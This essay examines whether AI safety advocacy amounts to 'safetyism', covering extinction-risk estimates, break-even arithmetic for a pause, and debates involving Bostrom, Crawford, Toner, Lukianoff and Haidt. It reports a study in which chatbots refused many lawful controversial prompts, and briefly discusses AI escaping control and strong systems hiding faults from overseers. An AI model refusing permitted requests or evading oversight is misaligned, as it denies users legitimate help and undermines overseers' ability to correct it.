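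The economist Tim Harford doubts that these estimates mean much. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he writes that forecasters become accountable when they define an event, set a deadline and wait, but nobody would be left to check a forecast of everyone's death. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, called a 10% chance "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A project involving Philip Tetlock, who also led the research on sacred values, offers a partial remedy. Its forecasters on AI also estimate the odds of smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which people can check and which may reveal something about larger ones. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those ceilings are well below Alexander's 33% for extinction, but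 few people would board a plane if the risk of dying were close to 5%.

In October 2026 Alexander responded to Pinker's doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason for it to do so just short of human ability. He adds that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. The models that translate best, he says, also write the best sonnets and forecasts, often without special training. The argument is strong, and the record of AI since 2019 supports it. But it shows only that AI will probably surpass people, and doesn't answer Petti's questions about destructive goals and human resistance.

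### A break-even sum

Even a rough probability is enough to take further the earlier comparison between the lives a pause would cost and those it might save. The following round figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a year's delay costs 1 million lives, because cures arrive a year later, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

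1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. If the total risk is 10%, the delay has to remove only one part in 800 of it. If the risk is 1%, it has to remove one part in 80. If the risk is below 0.0125%, no delay of this kind can pay for itself, even by removing the danger entirely. Critics who think the risk is that small can therefore oppose a pause on the same arithmetic that its supporters use.

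The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers makes this kind of calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. He is defending research, which does not delay cures, so his case is easier to make than the case for a pause. But the 0.1% is an assumption, as is every such figure for a pause, because nobody has measured how much risk a year's delay would remove.

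A delay could even increase risk. During a pause, less careful developers might catch up, or companies might stockpile computer chips and then advance suddenly. If safety research during the year removed 0.03 percentage points of risk and these effects added 0.02, the net reduction would be only 0.01 points, which is below the bar.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although disease mostly kills the old and extinction would kill children too. It leaves out other catastrophes that advanced AI might prevent. But a pause on new frontier systems would leave existing ones at work in hospitals and laboratories, so delay may do less harm than a forecast of all AI's benefits suggests.

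### When the stakes can justify anything

Critics can object that the calculation is rigged because extinction is so bad that it will outweigh any harm a safety measure does, but this is not quite true if only living people are counted. Removing a full percentage point of risk would save an expected 80 million lives, as many as 80 years of delay would lose at a million lives a year. That would justify a very long delay, but not a 90-year pause.

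The limit almost disappears when the calculation includes future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts them, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He summed up the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!" If a trillion future people are at stake, a year's delay that leads to a million deaths saves as many expected lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by one in a million. With ten quadrillion people, a reduction of one in ten billion is enough. No one could show that a precaution has less effect than that, so anyone who reasons this way will approve every precaution and reject every argument about the harm it does. Safety has then become a sacred value again, and the charge of safetyism is fair, even though the person making the calculation feels no taboo.

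Two points limit how far this supports the charge. Delay also carries tiny probabilities of disaster, since it might doom humanity by leaving it without a technology it needs, and the arithmetic is no help when nobody can tell which probability is larger. More importantly, advocates who put the risk at several per cent don't need the distant future for their case. Gowers counts only people now alive, and Collier says she isn't a longtermist, meaning someone who gives the far future great moral weight.

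Large stakes can also justify recklessness, as Bostrom's later work shows. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. Because they will otherwise die of ageing, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A LessWrong post on the paper notes that he assumes a life of about 1,400 years if superintelligence succeeds. On the crudest version of that reasoning, someone with 40 years left would gain years of life on average by accepting any risk of death below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42. Bostrom's fuller models include other considerations, such as the possibility that extra centuries matter less than the first decades. Accepting a high risk of catastrophe is still often the better choice in these models, though under many sets of assumptions he recommends moving quickly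 and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good."

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, replied in *Full speed ahead* that he finds such arguments for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's paper counts against the claim that people worried about extinction cannot weigh it against other goods, because few people have done more than Bostrom to make others worry about it.

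### Which shocks can teach

Lukianoff and Haidt argue against overprotection on the grounds that people grow stronger through small shocks. Applied to AI, their argument suggests that society should release systems, see what goes wrong and adapt. Much of modern safety developed this way. Crawford points out that the first cars had no seat belts, and that many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation before anyone introduced shielding. He calls learning from disasters a reliable path to safety, with the drawback that "people had to die" first.

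Many of AI's harms fit that pattern. A chatbot gives false advice, a bug stops a factory, or an AI-powered hack hits a company, as happened in 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The victims suffer losses, but somebody can find the cause, repair the system and warn others. An epidemic that someone designed with AI's help would be a harder case. Humanity would probably survive and learn from it, but the lesson wouldn't justify millions of deaths. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, and a permanent takeover, by an AI or by a dictator using one, could leave billions of people who understand the mistake but have no power to correct it.

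*Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay on the Progress Forum, describes the worry among those most afraid of superintelligence that there will be no Chernobyl "as a cautionary example", because the first AI to act against people will succeed. The accidents of 2026 suggest that there will be at least some warnings. But the failures of weak systems may be too different from those of strong ones to be useful, since a system that can outwit its overseers may hide the faults that a weaker one shows.

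One of Crawford's readers made the best point for the other side: nobody can tell in advance what the risks will be. Engineers learn from systems that exist. This is an argument against an early and broad halt, such as the six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023. Companies went on to build such systems, people survived them, and researchers learned from the systems' faults. It is a much weaker argument against a ban that begins at superintelligence, since engineers could still learn from all less powerful systems.

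### Crawford's solutionism

Some writers accept part of the charge and reject the rest. In his 2023 Roots of Progress essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford addresses people who love technology and are disgusted by predictions of doom. He agrees with them that concern for safety "has become an obsession" that has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments. He also notes that opponents of new technology have long used safety as a weapon. In the 1820s, before any locomotive passenger service existed, one British commentator hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

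Crawford nevertheless regards safety as one of progress's achievements, like wealth, and wants technologists to look for AI's dangers so they can solve them. His reasons are partly political. He thinks the public is already worried, and that if nobody offers a plan that lets development continue, some other plan will win. In his letters to Collier he favours testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards and strengthening defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposes licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve each system.

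Readers objected that Crawford was arguing against a view nobody held. One wrote that even the strongest supporters of AI progress do not see safety as the enemy, but object to too much of it, too early and of the wrong kind. Crawford conceded that he should perhaps have said that many see *concern* about safety as the enemy. To illustrate the distinction, he called containment buildings good nuclear safety because they helped to prevent casualties at Three Mile Island, and the American system of review and approval bad because regulators had no incentive to balance costs against benefits.

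The readers were largely right that hardly anyone opposes all safety, but their opponents deserve an equally fair reading. Hardly any AI safety advocate opposes all progress, so the argument has to be about particular measures. Crawford's nuclear example suggests a practical way to judge a measure, by asking whether the officials in charge are held responsible for the benefits they block as well as the accidents they allow.

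### Toner's dynamism

Toner makes a larger concession in "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI", a post in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. She thinks the word "safetyist" doesn't capture what annoys critics, and borrows a better description from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by the journalist Virginia Postrel. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a world regulated and engineered for stability and control.

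She writes that some AI safety policies are "quite stasist" by this measure. Her examples include the long-unquestioned belief that fewer leading AI projects would be better, attempts to keep dangerous models in few hands, and the push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. She helped run two workshops on licensing that year, which concluded that it was not feasible, at least for the time being. Her least favourite paper on existential risk is Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might be a black ball that destroys civilisation, and considers constant worldwide surveillance as a defence.

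Toner's description improves on the charge of safetyism because it applies to rules rather than states of mind. A licensing scheme can be rigid and centralised even if its designers weighed every drawback. Her description also counts against some accelerationists, since a world in which machines or a few companies make all the decisions would not be dynamic for anyone else. She favours measures that spread information and leave many people free to act on it, such as transparency rules, whistleblower protection, independent audits and, after some precautions, openly released models.

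Her proposals are weakest against the danger that advocates fear most. She admits that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed, and that she has no full solution. She replies that many dangerous technologies are more likely to be grey, with a risk that depends on how society handles them, and that people who plan only for black ones ignore the harm their plans would do in every other case. That is a good reason to reject worldwide surveillance as a general policy, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about superintelligence, because nobody yet knows whether superintelligence is black or grey.

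## How the concept's authors and the American right divide over AI

Lukianoff and Haidt defined safetyism together, but they disagree about how far governments should restrict new technology. Lukianoff fears that officials and large companies will use safety as a reason to control what AI may say. Haidt wants to keep much of AI away from children, and some critics say he has abandoned the argument of his own book.

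### Lukianoff and the control of knowledge

In February 2024 Lukianoff told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that overregulation was the "most chilling" threat the government posed to AI. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, he warned that a "regulatory panic" could let a few Americans decide which ideas, and even which questions, everyone else may explore. He said they would do this in the name of "safety" or "alignment", the effort to make AI act as people intend.

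He reasons that people get closer to the truth by testing claims and discarding false ones, which takes many independent people, including some who turn out to be wrong. He thinks AI could speed this up, as the printing press did. But he expects heavy regulation to favour a few existing companies, and if their models shared the same biases, users would have no rival models to check them against. He thinks such an oligopoly is more likely than a government monopoly.

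This is a good argument about disputed facts and political opinions, but it is weaker when he extends it to machines that escape control. He told the subcommittee that decentralised development offers a better chance of defeating "even Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and gave no reason. Rival AIs might restrain one another, but more developers also means more chances for one to lose control of a dangerous system.

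Lukianoff did not use the word "safetyism" in his testimony, and he does not regard AI as harmless. In *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, an article for *Reason*, he worries that algorithms increasingly shape what people know and question, and he asks for transparency and competition.

In 2026 Lukianoff and Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized state AI laws in *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*. They accept that people use AI for fraud, extortion and stalking, and want prosecutors to charge them with those crimes. They object to laws that supervise in advance what AI systems may say. State and federal lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145. The article's main example is a Colorado law that requires companies to take "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk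 systems. Lukianoff and Thierer think it will push developers towards bland answers that please regulators, and they warn conservatives against responding with a "right-coded censorship machine".

Colorado is not their best example. The law as passed in 2024 covered systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending, so its effect on what a chatbot says about politics would be indirect. The article also doesn't discuss AI that escapes control, in which case punishment afterwards could come too late. The catastrophe it does mention is Chinese supremacy in AI, which the historian Arthur Herman calls potentially worse for freedom than anything in science fiction. That harm is also speculative, but the article uses it as a reason to avoid restrictions.

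### Chatbots that refuse lawful requests

Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, does apply the word to AI. In *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* (2025), published by Lukianoff's organisation, FIRE, he contrasts "User Empowerment" with "Preemptive Safetyism". Under the first approach, AI is a neutral tool and the law punishes people who misuse it. Under the second, companies or governments treat some speech as harmful in itself and block it before anyone has produced it.

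In 2024 Mchangama's think tank tested six major chatbots with 268 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sports and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. When the researchers repeated the test in 2025, the chatbots refused about 25%.

This use of the word is closer to the book's than its use in the debate about extinction, a physical danger that wouldn't make anyone stronger. Lukianoff and Haidt criticized adults who treated offensive words as dangerous and shielded students from them. A chatbot that won't write one side of a debate about sport similarly shields its users from an argument that wouldn't endanger them and might help them think more clearly.

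Even so, a refusal rate doesn't show that anyone holds safety sacred. A company may decline a prompt for ordinary commercial reasons, because an embarrassing answer could harm its business more than annoying one user would. It may also be following public taste. In a survey of 33 countries by the same think tank, fewer than half the respondents in every country supported letting AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. The drop in refusals suggests that companies can correct excessive caution themselves, although the test can't show why they became less cautious.

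Mchangama uses the word too broadly when he calls China the most vivid case of preemptive safetyism. "Censorship" is more accurate, because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek avoids topics such as Tiananmen on the government's orders, and the government is protecting its own power more than anyone's feelings.

### Haidt on AI and children

Haidt took up AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, mentioned in passing the news that AI "might soon want to kill us all" in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*. Haidt has since concentrated on how AI affects young people.

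In February 2024 Haidt predicted that AI friends and lovers would be a "complete disaster for human development". His interviewer, Tyler Cowen, objected in *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media (Ep. 209)* that this was too strong a claim about something that hadn't happened yet. Newport, in *What’s Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?*, cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and mentions eight wrongful-death lawsuits over advice from ChatGPT. In November 2025 Haidt co-wrote an article telling parents not to give children AI companions. The lawsuits show that the worry has a basis, but not how common serious harm is.

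Haidt says that Silicon Valley has already run two uncontrolled experiments on children, one with social media and one with classroom computers. In *Social Psychologist Jonathan Haidt on A.I*, a clip posted by the media archive Grabien, he asks schools to keep AI out of elementary classrooms, where children learn basic skills, but says "in high school, we can experiment".

At the TED conference in April 2026, Haidt (2026) called his attitude "techno-skepticism" and gave it three principles: protect brain development through puberty, put people and books before screens in schools, and beware of artificial relationships for minors. He wants companies to prove that their products are safe before selling them to children. When asked about a middle ground for creative work on screens, he said of elementary schools, "Until it's proven safe, no." He admitted that he couldn't prove classroom devices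 had caused the fall in test scores, but pointed to Sweden, which returned to textbooks in 2023 after years of declining results.

His worries about AI extend to adults. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said AI would soon do almost everything better than people. He expects that to enrich the few who direct many AIs and leave others short of meaningful work and real friendships. He thinks a guaranteed income wouldn't help because people need to be useful. He did not discuss AI that escapes human control.

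Haidt does not appear to have taken a public position on superintelligence or a pause. Headlines in his newsletter, After Babel, mentioned neither subject between April and August 2026. His demand that companies prove safety first resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, but he makes it on behalf of children, and at Davos he said he didn't want laws that tell adults what to do.

### Whether Haidt has become a safetyist

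The Daily Beast's *The Coddling of the American Parent* (2024) accuses Haidt of arguing "the exact opposite" of his earlier book in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), which blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage mental illness. Haidt answers that adults overprotect children in the physical world and underprotect them online. He still wants children to cycle with friends and run errands alone. In his TED talk, he praised a mother in Utah whose seven-year-old bought lunch in a restaurant by himself and came out with his legs shivering, eager to do it again.

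Haidt's opposition to overprotecting children is more consistent with his worries about phones and AI companions than his critics allow. He calls the phone an "experience blocker" because it takes up time that children would otherwise spend playing, quarrelling and making up. An AI friend goes further because it is so agreeable that the child never has to deal with a difficult person. If children are antifragile, a companion that spares them all conflict overprotects them.

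Haidt's remedy fits the old book less well. The peanut trial that served as the book's model supports early, small and regular exposure, while he wants no social media accounts before 16. The Daily Beast objects that he offers no evidence for that age and says it would be better to teach children how to use the internet. Haidt replies that even educated parents who try hard can't control products built to be addictive. He also cites an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which college students wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram if they alone had to quit, but most would have paid to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. If that is typical, an age limit would help many teenagers get something they already want, though an experiment on college students is weak evidence about twelve-year-olds.

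The charge of safetyism fails in the strict sense, because Haidt names conditions under which he would accept the technology. He would welcome a school device that ran only lessons from Khan Academy, an educational charity, and he can imagine a role for AI therapists after years of testing. In *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World*, a guest essay that Haidt introduced, Mock (2025) argues that lawmakers should act on the available evidence without waiting for definitive proof. This position is precautionary, and better evidence could change it.

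Haidt is more vulnerable to criticism about the downsides of precautions. According to The Daily Beast, he once defended limits on social media by comparing them to Pascal's wager, the argument that a believer loses little if God doesn't exist and gains a great deal if he does. Someone who thinks a precaution has almost no downside has no trade-off to consider, but these limits do have one, because some isolated teenagers, including gay and transgender ones, find help online that they can't get at home.

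Haidt has also made a considerable concession on the older theory. In Reason's *Regulating Smartphones?* (2024), he says that the decline of free play seemed to weaken millennials without making them anxious or depressed, which implies that overprotection alone did not cause the rise in mental illness that the 2018 book set out to explain. In the conservative Daily Wire's *Jonathan Haidt’s Fear Of Screens Misses The Bigger Picture*, Czerniawski in effect uses the older theory against him, arguing that the shape of modern childhood is more to blame than the devices.

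### Where the two authors collide

Lukianoff admired *The Anxious Generation* but thought some of its proposed laws "go too far". His reasons, quoted in *'The Anxious Generation' And the First Amendment* (Morrissey, 2024), were that rules aimed at minors would also affect adults' rights and that government interventions tend to grow. FIRE had already sued Utah over a law that required all social media users to prove their age. Mchangama also opposes Haidt. He and the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff argue that even if the harms are as bad as Haidt believes, bans won't necessarily reduce them. They compare the campaign to the trial of Socrates for corrupting the young.

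Haidt answered critics on the right in a July 2026 interview with Sayers (2026), the editor of the British magazine UnHerd. He agreed that governments shouldn't judge speech and asked them to regulate platform design instead, for example by stopping night-time notifications or contact between strangers and twelve-year-olds. He said age checks need not end anonymity, because a phone could send a platform a single "yes" or "no" when someone opens an account. He urged people who were wary after Covid restrictions to watch for abuses, but insisted that the present situation was unworkable.

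Australia barred under-16s from social media accounts in December 2025. Haidt weakened his case by adding that countries following its example could "go in harder and harder". Sayers said a libertarian would hear that as a tightening noose. Haidt replied that the pressure would be on companies rather than speech.

Haidt's distinction between design and content is useful for notifications but much less useful for chatbots, because what a chatbot says is most of the product. A rule that an AI companion must never tell a child it cares would be sensible design to Haidt. But it is also a rule about words, and Lukianoff and Thierer argue that AI systems are in an important sense "made of speech". Haidt and Lukianoff can't settle this disagreement by appealing to their shared concept of safetyism.

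### Conservatives and the memory of Covid

The American right is similarly divided. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) describes the Trump coalition as a "shotgun marriage" between social conservatives, who value order, and technology libertarians, who want to innovate without asking permission. It traces the right's hostility to AI rules to "Biden-era safetyism". Many Trump voters saw pandemic restrictions as signs of fear and weakness, so they saw President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same way, and warnings of extinction reminded them of climate activists.

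The essay uses the pandemic more carefully than Lind's comparison between Covid and AI extinction does, because it explains why people distrust a warning without treating their distrust as proof that the warning is false. It leaves open whether fears of extinction are reasonable. It is less careful about the pandemic itself, which it calls "deadly-but-not-really-that-deadly", although more than a million Americans died.

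The American Affairs essay nevertheless opposes leaving AI unregulated. In 2025 some Republicans tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the president's main budget bill, which would also have cancelled existing state laws. Social conservatives and defenders of states' rights resisted, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The essay sides with these opponents and proposes that companies verify users' ages and let minors use chatbots only with a parent's consent, or a teacher's in class. It argues that most of the harm to children comes from the friendly, humanlike interface, which companies can change without giving up AI's ability to discover drugs or run factories. It cites Haidt's work on smartphones to support its own call for caution, although it also uses his concept of safetyism to criticise liberal caution.

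Supporters of deregulation reply that any restraint helps China. The essay answers that the United States was careful even in the nuclear arms race, testing its weapons over "uninhabited Pacific atolls". That history is wrong, because the government first moved the people of Bikini off their atoll, and it also exploded about a hundred bombs in the open air in Nevada. The essay's better answer is that flirtatious chatbots for teenagers contribute nothing to national security. It also admits that age limits would do nothing about existential risk, so a reader can accept the whole proposal without deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous.

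### Vance, Trump and the populists

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the deregulators' case at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned, much as Lukianoff had, that established companies may ask for safety rules that mainly protect themselves. Vance did not use the word "safetyism". He distinguished between protecting children from online predators and stopping adults from reading opinions that a government calls misinformation. Haidt relies on that distinction to predict that design rules would satisfy Vance, who in 2026 was attacking Britain's Online Safety Act as censorship.

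By late 2026 the administration's position was harder to classify. In September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails" in early November, but later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". None of these remarks includes the word "safetyism" either. Meanwhile, the government had been stricter in practice than Trump was in his remarks. As Lawfare described in October, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Such case-by-case restrictions, imposed by officials without a settled law, are close to what Lukianoff feared.

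Other parts of the right want much stronger limits. Mowshowitz lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the most prominent signers of the Statement on Superintelligence. Both men attacked Covid vaccine mandates, so people can resent pandemic rules and still support limits on AI. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Pause AI and the Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it.
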